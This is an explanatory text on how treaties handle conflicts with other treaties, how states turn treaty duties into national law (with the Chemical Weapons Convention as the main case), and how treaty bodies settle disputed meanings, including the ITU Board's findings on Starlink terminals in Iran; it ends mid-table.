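The Cartagena Protocol's drafters could not agree on how it should relate to trade law. Farm exporters, including the three countries that later sued Europe, wanted a savings clause for the WTO agreements. Europe and many developing countries did not want the Protocol to rank below those agreements. The compromise put both positions in the preamble. One recital emphasises that the Protocol does not imply "a change in the rights and obligations" of a party under existing agreements. The next adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

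Suppose Northland and Southland have joined both the Protocol and the WTO. Northland refuses Southland's modified maize because the science is uncertain, and Southland replies that the WTO rules require a risk assessment. Southland argues that those rules still apply in full, citing the recital on existing rights. Northland answers that the Protocol is the later treaty and so prevails under Article 30(3) or (4). Southland replies that the recital on existing rights is a savings clause, which reverses that order under Article 30(2). Northland then cites the other recital, which expressly denies any subordination. Both governments have read the text correctly, so the text does not settle whether Northland may refuse the maize.

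UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity has the same problem in its main text. Under Article 20, parties must make the convention and their other treaties support each other "without subordinating this Convention to any other treaty". But under the article's second paragraph, nothing in the convention modifies their rights and obligations under other treaties.

Such clauses get opposed governments to sign, and they encourage officials to look for a way of complying with both treaties, which often exists. They fail when no such way exists, which is when a priority rule is needed.

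The study group advised drafters to make conflict clauses clear and specific, tie them to particular provisions, and where appropriate link them to a way of settling disputes. A and B could have followed this advice by adding two sentences to their flood-warning treaty: "If Article 4 of this treaty requires more power than Article 2 of the border radio treaty allows, Article 4 prevails between states bound by both. No party may operate a transmitter under Article 4 whose signal in the territory of a state outside this treaty exceeds what a 10-watt transmitter at the border would produce, unless that state agrees." Under the second sentence, A would have to aim its antenna away from C, get C's consent, or build the transmitter elsewhere.

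## Turning treaty duties into national law

In the flood-warning example, A promised to keep its strong signal out of C. That promise binds A's government, but a private company may run the transmitter. If the company points its antenna at C, an official needs authority under A's own law to make it stop. In some countries, a court can apply the treaty to the company directly. In others, the government needs implementing legislation, which is a statute or regulation that turns the treaty duty into rules for officials, companies and individuals.

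### How treaties enter national law

The Dutch constitution gives direct effect to treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone. Dutch courts apply these provisions once the government has published them, and set aside any statute that conflicts with them (Articles 93 and 94). A court still cannot jail someone under a treaty that bans a chemical but sets no penalty, so the Netherlands also passes laws to implement such treaties.

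In the United Kingdom, ministers conclude treaties, but a treaty does not change anyone's rights or duties under domestic law until Parliament legislates. Otherwise, ministers could change the law by signing a treaty. British governments therefore usually wait for Parliament to pass the necessary legislation before they ratify.

China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratify important treaties. It does not rank treaties against statutes, so which one prevails depends on the field of law. The Civil Procedure Law directs courts to follow a treaty where it differs from that law. In 2002, the Supreme People's Court directed judges in trade administration disputes to apply Chinese law and, if a provision has two reasonable meanings, to choose the one that fits the treaty.

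An agreement concluded by the European Union binds EU institutions and member states. It ranks above ordinary EU legislation but below the EU's founding treaties. A company or individual can rely on a provision of the agreement in court only if the provision is clear and unconditional and the nature of the agreement allows it. The EU Court of Justice has generally not let them rely on WTO agreements, partly because the courts of the EU's main trading partners do not apply those agreements directly.

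### Treaties in American courts

The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts apply only some of them, called self-executing treaties, without a statute. Whether a treaty is self-executing can depend on how it is translated. In 1829 the Supreme Court read a treaty with Spain, which said that land grants in Florida "shall be ratified and confirmed", as a promise that Congress would pass a confirming law. Four years later the justices looked at the Spanish text, which could also mean that the grants "shall remain" confirmed, and decided that the treaty had confirmed them by itself.

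The modern case is *Medellín v. Texas*. Police had never told José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In 2008 the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three.

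The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty to Mexico. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. The Supreme Court read this as a commitment to act later through the political branches, so the Charter gave state courts no rule to apply. The president could not create one alone. Congress could have, but it passed nothing, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

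Justice Breyer objected in dissent that a treaty with many parties will rarely specify how it takes effect inside each of them, because their legal systems differ. A British negotiator, for example, has no reason to ask for such a clause when Britain will need a statute anyway. This is a strong objection to relying on a treaty's wording to decide whether it is self-executing. The Senate has since reduced the uncertainty by usually declaring whether a treaty is self-executing when it approves it.

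If a self-executing treaty conflicts with a federal statute, American courts apply the newer of the two. Congress can therefore override a treaty in domestic law, but the United States still owes its treaty duties to the other countries. Since *The Charming Betsy* (1804), judges have avoided reading a statute in a way that violates international law if another reasonable reading is available. In 1987 Congress ordered the Palestine Liberation Organization's offices in the United States to close. A federal judge held that the order did not cover the organisation's mission to the United Nations, because a 1947 agreement required the United States to let such missions operate and Congress had not clearly overridden it.

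Most American international agreements never go to the Senate for the two-thirds vote that the Constitution requires for treaties. These executive agreements, as the government calls them, bind the United States under international law just as treaties do. Their effect at home depends on who approved them. If Congress passes a law approving the agreement, as it does for trade deals, that law has the same force as any other statute. An agreement that rests only on the president's powers generally cannot override a statute, and the next president can abandon it more easily. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left it, rejoined and left again.

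### Matching each duty to an authority

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires extensive national law because most of the world's toxic chemicals are in private factories. *National Implementation Measures*, by VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws, sets out the two main duties. Article VII requires each party to adopt the measures it needs, especially criminal law, and to report them. Article VI requires each party to ensure that people make and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. The rules on inspections are mostly in the Convention's Verification Annex.

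An official implementing a treaty should list each duty separately, because different authorities will usually be responsible for different duties. In the United States, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets out who is responsible for most of the duties under that convention.

| Duty under the Convention | American provision | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ban chemical weapons for everyone in the country and for nationals abroad, with criminal penalties | Section 201 | Justice Department |
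| Name a national authority as the contact point | Section 101 | State Department |
| Declare plants that make or use listed chemicals | Title IV and regulations under it | Commerce Department |
| Admit inspectors | Title III | State Department, with a judge if the owner refuses |
| Protect business secrets | Sections 103 and 404 | Government agencies and federal courts |

The United States took more than two years to turn the Chemical Weapons Convention into national law. It ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The Senate took up an implementing bill that year, printed in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, but Congress did not pass the final act until October 1998. The Commerce and State departments proposed rules in July 1999, and the State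 Department issued its final rule on samples, records and inspections that December. American companies' declarations reached the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, in 2000, about three years late. In the meantime, other countries with large chemical industries complained that inspectors were visiting their factories but not American ones.

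Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in May. The act requires the government to report to Parliament every year. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* records that Britain sent the OPCW its forecasts of 2026 activity in August and September 2025, and that organisations file their declarations through a secure database. China ratified the convention on the same day as the United States. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a joint meeting of ministries coordinates implementation, with similar arrangements at local level.

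The American act contains several provisions to reassure factory owners. An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation must accompany each inspection team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, presumably so that an inspection for chemical weapons does not turn into a search for pollution offences. If an inspector reveals a trade secret, the company can seek compensation from the US government, which cannot claim immunity. The government must then impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years. Other countries could reasonably find the sanctions excessive, but compensation is a sensible way to gain the support of companies that have to admit inspectors for the state's benefit.

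### Getting inspectors through a private gate

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects private premises against unreasonable searches. Under section 305 of the act, the government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". The next step depends on the type of inspection.

For a routine inspection of a declared plant, the government applies to a judge for an administrative warrant. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing, but it files a sworn statement that the Convention covers the plant, that the OPCW chose the plant by the agreed procedure, and that the visit is within the limits on the number and length of inspections. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

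A party to the treaty can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a violation. If the site's owner refuses entry, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act. That could be hard to show if the accusing state has only a satellite photograph or an informant it will not name. But the Verification Annex requires the inspected state to give access within 108 hours of the inspection team's arrival in the country.

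The warrant rules are nevertheless fairly easy to defend under the Convention. Part X of the Annex requires the inspected state to allow "the greatest degree of access" while taking account of its constitutional obligations on searches and seizures. If the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. An American judge's refusal to issue a warrant would therefore not automatically put the United States in breach, as long as the government offered records, interviews or other evidence.

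### The president's power to refuse

Section 307 of the act is much harder to reconcile with the Convention. It allows the president to refuse an inspection anywhere in the country after deciding that it could endanger national security, and the U.S. Code contains the same wording.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to permit a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. The OPCW's Executive Council, a board of 41 states, can stop an inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The inspected state cannot stop the inspection, but it can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, logging off computers or limiting the analysis of samples to listed chemicals. It may take measures necessary to protect national security, but may not use them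 to conceal a violation.

The president's power under section 307 to "deny a request to inspect any facility" most naturally covers refusing a whole inspection. Using it that way would put the United States in breach of the Convention. The United States could not have obtained this power by reservation either, because Article XXII forbids reservations to the Convention's articles. In defense of section 307, an official could follow *The Charming Betsy* and read the section's opening words, "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", as limiting the president to what managed access allows, such as keeping inspectors out of one room.

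Section 307 permits a refusal but doesn't require one, so under the strict definition it doesn't conflict with the treaty until a president uses it. No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 28 years, so the power remained untested in the situation where it would matter most. The exception may still have done some harm, because a state with something to hide can cite it. Britain's act handles national security less bluntly. It lets a minister authorise inspectors to use their access rights under the Verification Annex, subject to the Annex's limits.

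### Samples that may not leave the country

Section 304(f) of the American act forbids sending samples from an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Under the Verification Annex, inspectors analyse samples on site where possible, but may send them to outside laboratories that the OPCW has designated if they consider it necessary. At least two such laboratories must then analyse the samples.

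The sample ban has a better legal basis than the president's power under section 307, although it seems to contradict the Convention more plainly, since it forbids what the Annex allows inspectors to do. The United States included the same condition in its instrument of ratification, so other parties had notice of it. The condition works as a reservation, and Article XXII allows reservations to the annexes if they are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. No party seems to have objected formally, so the others probably accepted it by staying silent.

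It is still debatable whether the American ban on exporting samples is compatible with the Convention's purpose. The United States was mainly concerned about industrial espionage, because a sample can reveal how a company makes a product. The OPCW has designated American laboratories in the past, so inspectors might be able to get two analyses without exporting anything, but both laboratories would then be in the country under suspicion. If every party imposed the same ban, a government without a designated laboratory could keep its samples away from any independent one. Critics of the American act say India followed its example on samples. Governments have generally been less vocal than these critics, and none has taken the United States to the International Court of Justice over either provision.

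### A chemical weapon on a door handle

The act's criminal definition also caused trouble, because Congress followed the Convention's broad wording closely. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. It counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, research or law enforcement. (The parties later had to clarify how far the law-enforcement purpose extends to incapacitating chemicals.)

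Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. Over several months she spread two irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and door handle at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed them and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons act, and she received a six-year sentence.

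In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Six held that the act did not cover her conduct, because Congress does not normally take over the policing of local crime from the states without saying so clearly, and because nobody would ordinarily call her chemicals a chemical weapon. The majority observed that, on the government's reading, a parent who poisoned the family goldfish with vinegar could face a serious federal charge.

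Justice Scalia replied that the act's definition was clear and covered Bond. He had the better argument on the text, since the act lists its exceptions and revenge is not one of them. He would have overturned the conviction because, in his view, Congress had no constitutional power to pass such a law, even to carry out a treaty. The majority avoided ruling on that question, and a ruling could have affected the implementation of many other treaties.

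The Convention obliges the United States to forbid private persons from doing anything the Convention forbids governments to do. The majority in *Bond* noted that state criminal law could deal with cases like Bond's. If another government complained of a gap, the United States could point to the states' laws against assault. It would have more trouble using *Bond* to support a narrow reading of the Convention. A court ruling can count as subsequent practice, but the majority interpreted a statute and expressly left the Convention's scope undecided.

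Congress could have prevented the problem by testing the definition on minor cases. It could then have limited the federal offence to cases that threaten many people, involve a listed chemical or have a foreign link, and left other poisonings to the states. Treaty drafters can test their definitions the same way before signature.

### Checking an agreement before it binds

The US Supreme Court does not give advisory opinions, so it did not rule on the act's definition until 16 years after Congress passed the act. Under Article 218(11) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state or EU institution can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with EU law. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its founding treaties.

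The European Parliament used this procedure for an agreement that the EU and Canada had signed in June 2014. Airlines would have sent Canada passenger records, including names, itineraries and payment details, for automated security checks. Canada could have kept the records for five years.

In Opinion 1/15, delivered in July 2017, the Court held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted because several provisions violated the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It accepted that Canada could receive such data and check them before a flight arrived. But the draft allowed airlines to transfer sensitive data, such as information revealing a passenger's religion, without sufficient justification, and it defined some data categories too vaguely. Canadian officials could also use the records during a passenger's stay without prior approval from a court or independent body, and keep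 them after the passenger left even if nothing suggested a risk.

The two sides renegotiated and signed a revised agreement in October 2024. Ten years was a long delay for a security measure, but it spared the EU a repeat of 2006, when the Court struck down the decisions behind a similar agreement with the United States that was already in force. That agreement bound the European Community for 90 days after notice of termination, and the Community could not cite its own law as a reason not to comply. The Court therefore let the transfers continue until the end of September. A government that doubts whether its courts will accept an agreement should find out before it ratifies.

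### How many states have finished

The OPCW reports each year on seven "initial measures" that every party should have in its law. They cover definitions, controls on chemicals and their transfer, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a power to issue regulations, and a national authority. At the end of July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties (67%) had legislation on all seven, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had legislation on some, and 27 had none or had not reported any.

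The number of parties with complete legislation has risen slowly, from 107 in 2013 to 118 in OPCW (2021) and 128 in OPCW (2024). All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have complete legislation, compared with 25 of the 52 in Africa. The OPCW blames competing priorities, elections, staff turnover and a lack of legal expertise. Of the 27 parties without reported legislation, 25 have had a draft at some point, but some drafts have been stalled for years.

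Governments supply these figures themselves. The OPCW queries inconsistencies and reviews some laws, but it generally keeps a party's previous entry if the party does not reply. The seven measures also do not test for exceptions that go further than the Convention allows, so the United States counts as complete despite section 307.

The gap is larger for the newest chemicals. In 2019 the parties added several nerve agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 parties had reported that it applied in their national law. Some countries copy the list into a statute, which they have to amend after each change. Others refer directly to the Convention's list. If a law refers to the list "as amended", it stays current, but the legislature gives up its vote on each addition. For a fast-changing technology, keeping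 the law current is usually worth giving up that vote, if the government publishes each change and gives companies time to adjust.

### A checklist for implementation

An official or an outside reviewer can use these questions to judge whether a state has finished implementing a treaty. Each answer should name a provision, a document or a person.

1. Does every treaty duty have a national provision and an authority responsible for it? If a duty needs no legislation, has someone recorded why?
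2. Does the law bind companies, individuals, provinces and, where the treaty requires it, nationals abroad?
3. Can inspectors enter a private site within the treaty's deadline if the owner refuses? A practice run with a judge will show more than the statute.
4. Is any national exception wider than the treaty allows, and if so, does a valid reservation cover it?
5. Do the penalties apply to serious violations without also covering trivial cases that a court may refuse to punish?
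6. When the treaty body changes a list or a limit, on what date does the change take effect at home?
7. Does the responsible authority have the staff and money to do the work, and did it file its last declarations on time?
8. Does someone outside that authority, such as a parliament, receive a regular report and have the power to question it?

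## Settling a disputed meaning through the treaty's own bodies

Two governments can each have complete legislation and still disagree about what a treaty requires. Many treaties set up a body, such as a conference of the parties, a board of experts or a small commission, that can consider such a question without a court. Since March 2023, Iran has been using one of these bodies, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, to try to get SpaceX's Starlink service switched off on its territory. The Board has largely accepted Iran's reading of the rules, but in June 2026 Iran was still reporting working terminals.

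### Who answers for a satellite

A state is responsible for the satellite systems that its notifying administration registers with the ITU. For the Starlink filings in this case, that state is Norway, although SpaceX is an American company. The filings also name the United States as an "associated" administration.

The Board that hears complaints about such systems has twelve members. The ITU's plenipotentiary conference elects them, and they sit as independent experts, usually three times a year. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, a page that collects the Board's findings, relies mainly on three texts:

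- **Article 18 of the Radio Regulations.** Under No. 18.1, no private person or company may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government to which the station is subject.
- **Resolution 22.** The WRC of 2019 adopted it and the next one revised it. A ground terminal may transmit in a country only if that country has authorised it. The notifying administration must limit terminals to authorised ones "to the extent practicable". If others appear anyway, the country where they are must do what it can to stop them, and the notifying administration must cooperate to the maximum extent possible.
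- **Resolution 25.** This older resolution covers personal communications by satellite. In the Board's view, complying with it means getting authorisation from each country where the terminals operate.

Iran has never licensed Starlink. It told the Board that people had smuggled the terminals in and used them with subscriptions registered at foreign addresses. *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (Tirone, 2026) gives an estimate of 50,000 smuggled terminals.

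Norway and the United States have said that their licences confine SpaceX to countries that have authorised the service, that nobody markets or activates terminals in Iran, and that the company has disabled every terminal Iran identified. In their view, Resolution 22 does not explicitly require anyone to search for the rest. The Board thinks the operator must do what it can to stop unauthorised transmissions once a government has reported them, even if that government cannot say where each terminal is.

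### From a reminder to a finding of non-compliance

Iran first complained in March 2023 but gave no details of its investigation. The Board reminded Norway of the rules and asked Iran for evidence. By the Board's next meeting, Iran had measurements showing that a Starlink terminal inside the country could connect to an Internet exchange abroad. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau had written to Norway on 1 June and received no reply. The Board was still somewhat uncertain whether the transmissions were unauthorised, so it asked how Iran had run the test and whether the subscription had an Iranian address.

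Iran's answers satisfied the Board in October 2023. Starlink's terms of service forbid customers to use terminals in unauthorised countries, but the Board held that the operator was still responsible for disabling them. It asked Norway and the United States to take immediate action. De Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran* dates this decision to 27 October.

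In March 2024 Norway objected that Resolution 25 covers only systems below 3 GHz, and Starlink's user terminals work at higher frequencies. The Board answered that the operative part of the resolution mentions no frequency range. The United States argued that it was impractical for an operator to verify the location of every terminal. The Board pointed out that users in Iran received a warning message in English and Persian, which suggested that the system was already checking where they were.

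Three months later the Board noted that Starlink had cut off terminals by location in several other countries, and asked for the same in Iran. That November it defined the duty more carefully. An operator need not remove a country from its satellites' coverage or track terminals that other countries have licensed. But it must act once a government reports unauthorised transmissions, even if that government cannot supply details of the terminals. The Board also asked what made Iran different from the countries where Starlink had disabled terminals.

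Norway and the United States replied in March 2025 that nobody had provided evidence of unauthorised terminals operating in Iran. The Board disagreed, citing "reliable information available", and concluded that an operator able to locate such terminals was required to disable them. The United States disputed this reading, and in July the Board explained its reasoning in full. It said the 2019 conference had expected that the operator might need to intervene where the territory's government had failed, and had not limited the means of doing so. The Board concluded that Resolution 22 therefore contained an "implied requirement" to use any means available and necessary, to the maximum extent possible. This was slightly more cautious than its March conclusion, because the Board now said that compliance "could involve" locating and disabling terminals remotely, if the operator had that capability.

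Better evidence of Starlink's capability came in October 2025, when SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. At its 100th meeting, in November, the Board inferred from this that the company could find and switch off terminals remotely. Norway was now unwilling to enforce the Board's decisions without an explicit rule, and it denied that the Board had a mandate to interpret the intentions of the 2019 conference. The Board replied that no explicit rule required Iran to find every terminal first, either, and that such a "narrow interpretation" would give Iran an impossible task and defeat the purpose of the resolution.

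In March 2026 the United States accused the Board of exceeding its mandate under Article 14 of the ITU Constitution. The Board cited No. 96 in that article, which lets it consider matters that its rules of procedure cannot resolve. It found that Norway's actions did not comply with Article 18 or the two resolutions. It also concluded that it had no authority to suspend a system's frequency assignments over a notifying administration's failure to comply with Resolution 22.

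That summer, Iran again asked for a suspension. According to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), neither Norway nor the United States responded, and the Board repeated its March decisions. It added that it could not extend separate rules on terminals in motion to cases under Resolution 22 without an express decision by a WRC.

At the same meeting, the Board told the Bureau to delete a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, from the international frequency register. The Bureau had asked China to show that the network was still in use and had sent two reminders, but China had not replied. No. 13.6 of the Radio Regulations provides for cancellation in such cases. China lost the registration for not replying, while Norway kept all of its registrations for Starlink.

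### How good the Board's reading is

Norway has a reasonable textual argument. A duty to cooperate is weaker than a duty to disable, and the words "to the extent practicable" leave the notifying administration some discretion. Item 1.5 on the agenda of the 2027 conference also concerns new measures against unauthorised terminals, which suggests that some governments think the existing rules are inadequate. The Board has said that it applies the current rules in its decisions and takes no account of those talks.

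But what is practicable depends on what the operator can do. Space Intel Report noted in January 2026 that Uganda had needed only 24 hours to get illegal terminals switched off. In July 2025, Norway relied on its operator's statement that checking every terminal worldwide would not be practicable. By November it was relying on the absence of an explicit requirement, and neither government had specifically explained to the Board what made Iran different. The Board's reading is better, at least for terminals that Starlink can already locate.

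It was less consistent about who had to act. In 2023 and 2024 it made demands of the United States as an associated administration. In November 2025 it concluded that an associated administration has no obligations under the Radio Regulations and is named only for information. Four months later it again made demands of the United States, this time because the country had itself registered other satellite systems that support Starlink. That is a sounder basis, but the change gave the United States a fair reason to complain about the earlier demands.

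The American complaint about the mandate is weaker, because the Board could hardly decide whether Norway had complied with Resolution 22 without interpreting it. An ITU announcement of November 2026, in Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026), describes the Board as responsible for the "application and interpretation" of the Radio Regulations, though a press release is not a legal text. The Board has also shown some care about its limits. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that the Board deferred two late letters from Iran's mission in Geneva to its next meeting, and that one member thought much of their content fell outside the mandate.

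The factual record is less detailed than the legal reasoning. The Board has repeatedly relied on public information without identifying it in its published findings. Iran told the Board that the terminals were small and portable and that the country was large and mountainous, but did not describe what it had done to find them. The Board asked for details in July 2025 and noted in November that Iran had still not provided them. In March 2026 Iran said that no equipment could locate every terminal in the country.

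Iranian officials have made bolder claims at home. In Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*, the secretary of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace says that specialists have tested several systems for identifying and managing satellite communications, and that they disrupted about 80% of Starlink's data packets in Iran during unrest in December. No independent source has confirmed the figure. Both statements could be true, because jamming a signal does not require knowing where each terminal is. Iran should still give the Board a clearer account of what it can do, since Resolution 22 also obliges Iran to act.

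### Publicity, and the people using the terminals

Publication is the strongest measure the Board has taken. A 2022 ITU resolution lets a government ask the Board to publish its case on a dedicated page. The Board twice told Iran that this was premature, then agreed in March 2025 after it had not received the explanations it wanted. Norway and the United States objected because the interpretation was still in dispute, but the Board ordered publication that November. Readers can now follow the Board's findings, but not always the arguments behind them. For example, only registered users can open ITU's *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

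In October 2026 Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and handed him a protest note that relied on the Board's conclusions, as Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway's inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations* reports. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using Starlink against it. It had already taken that complaint to the UN committee on outer space in February, where it called the service an unauthorised military use of a commercial satellite network.

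A successful complaint would have harmed the people using the terminals by removing one of their last connections to the outside world. Tirone reports that Starlink let protesters coordinate while the authorities were blacking out other communications. Iran's government has said it would accept Starlink if the company followed Iran's rules. Eisa Zarepour, then communications minister, told Mehr News that satellite providers were welcome on that condition, especially in some 3,500 villages without fast Internet. A provider that followed those rules presumably could not keep people online during a blackout.

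The ITU Constitution recognises the public's right to use international telecommunications (Article 33), but it also lets a state cut off private messages that appear dangerous to its security (Article 34). The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers", within limits. Iran, Norway and the United States are all parties to the Covenant, so an interpreter could take it into account under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention. In its published findings, the Board treats the case as a licensing matter and does not weigh the public's interest in receiving information. That interest may partly explain Norway's reluctance. If so, Norway would do better to say so openly than to rely on a narrow reading of "cooperate".

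### What goes to the 2027 conference

The plenipotentiary conference in Doha could have discussed the Board's powers in November 2026, but neither those powers nor Starlink appears in the list of agreed priorities that IT-Online published. The conference also elected the Board that will sit from 2027 to 2030, and Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) gives the results. Six of the twelve current members keep their seats, and the newcomers include an American, Jennifer Warren. Members do not act for their governments, but with half its members new, the Board may see the case differently.

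The next decision is up to the WRC that opens on 18 October 2027. The Board will report to it on the difficulties of applying Resolution 22, and agenda item 1.5 allows delegates to write new rules. They could require operators to block terminals by location, or give the Board the power to suspend. They could also confirm that an operator need only act on terminals that a government has identified. These conferences usually work by consensus, so the United States would have a good chance of stopping a rule it strongly opposed. By then, Iran will have waited more than four and a half years, mostly for compliance with a reading that the Board first adopted in 2023.

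### A vote on incapacitating chemicals

The parties to a treaty can also vote on what it means. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. Over 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Fentanyl acts on the central nervous system, and nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person inhales.

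The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", provided the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. On one reading, the police may use any chemical that suits the task, including an anaesthetic. Critics of that reading feared that governments would develop anaesthetic aerosols for the police and end up with weapons that an army could use.

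Australia raised the issue formally in 2014. Australia, Switzerland and the United States later sponsored a decision that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The Convention's annual conference adopted the decision on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against it.

Russia objected that the conference was presenting a new prohibition as an interpretation of the Convention, and that only an amendment could add one. The choice of procedure mattered because a single negative vote defeats an amendment under Article XV, so Russia could have blocked one alone. A decision on a matter of substance needs only two-thirds of the votes cast if consensus fails, and this one received 89%.

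The sponsors could answer that they were only applying the condition about types and quantities. This is plausible, because police cannot use a chemical in a controlled way if they cannot control the dose. But only 85 of the Convention's 193 parties (44%) voted for the decision. Because ten voted against it, the decision does not show an agreement between the parties, and a tribunal could use it at most as supplementary evidence. The governments that voted for it can hardly claim the wider permission for themselves now, but Russia, whose conduct prompted much of the concern, still can.

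### Iron in the ocean

Parties that reach consensus on a reading may still want a binding rule. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron in the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands. It hoped to sell carbon credits, because iron makes plankton grow and plankton take up carbon dioxide. Scientists questioned how much of the carbon would stay in the sea and worried about the effects on marine life.

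The 1972 London Convention and its 1996 Protocol control dumping at sea. Both exclude "placement of matter for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof" from the definition of dumping, as long as the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims. A company could argue that putting the iron in the water was not dumping, because it wanted the iron there and was not disposing of it.

The treaties' scientific advisers published a warning about ocean fertilisation in June 2007. In October 2008 the parties to both treaties agreed by consensus that the treaties cover it. They treated legitimate scientific research as placement, which governments should assess case by case, and all other fertilisation as contrary to the treaties' aims. This settled the meaning of the disputed phrase about 16 months after the warning. The resolution is not binding in itself, but because nobody opposed it, it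 is much better evidence of an agreed meaning than the vote on chemicals.

It did not stop a company working with a village in Haida Gwaii, off Canada's west coast, from spreading roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific in July 2012. The company said it wanted to restore salmon stocks. Canada belongs to both treaties, and its officials searched the company's offices the following year.

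In October 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would turn the reading into a binding rule. It would prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering, except those for which a government may issue a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, and only research can get a permit. To take effect, the amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the Protocol's parties, which is more than thirty governments. Ten years after its adoption, only about half a dozen had accepted it.

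The slow progress creates a legal risk. A company could argue that the original treaty does not cover fertilisation, since the parties would not otherwise have needed an amendment, and that the amendment is not yet in force. The parties can answer that they never withdrew the 2008 resolution. Drafters who follow this route should state in the amendment that it confirms the existing reading, so that nobody can use a delay in ratification to dispute that reading.

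### A commission that met in private

The two parties to the ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about compliance. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year and could not publish its proceedings unless both sides agreed.

One of their questions concerned radars. Article VI barred both sides from testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, but the treaty did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, operating while ballistic missiles were in flight. The Soviet Union could reply that it needed radars for safety and measurement at its test ranges, and the United States had itself said during the negotiations that it would exempt radars used for those purposes.

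The Americans raised the matter in the commission in early 1975, and the activity soon stopped. In November 1978 the commissioners signed an agreed statement on what counted as testing in an ABM mode and how each side could use air defence radars at test ranges. They added a further understanding in 1985. Privacy probably helped, because the Soviet Union could change what it was doing without admitting a breach.

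The same commission failed to resolve a dispute over a larger radar, which American satellites found under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. The commissioners discussed it for years without result, and Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, complained that the commission was a place for sweeping Soviet violations under the carpet. The Soviet Union admitted only in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty. A similar commission later failed to resolve the dispute over a missile that ended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

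A privately agreed meaning may also need approval at home. In 1997 the commission produced agreements on how to tell permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from prohibited defences. President Clinton promised to submit them to the Senate but never did, so they never took effect.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Speed | Legal force | Who can block it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
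| Radio Regulations Board | Seven months to the first request to disable terminals | A finding of non-compliance, with no power to suspend under Resolution 22 | Nobody can veto the finding, but a government can ignore it | The Board repeats a decision and receives no reply |
| Conference vote on chemicals | Seven years from Australia's first paper | Supplementary evidence of meaning | More than a third of the votes cast | The states whose conduct is in question vote against |
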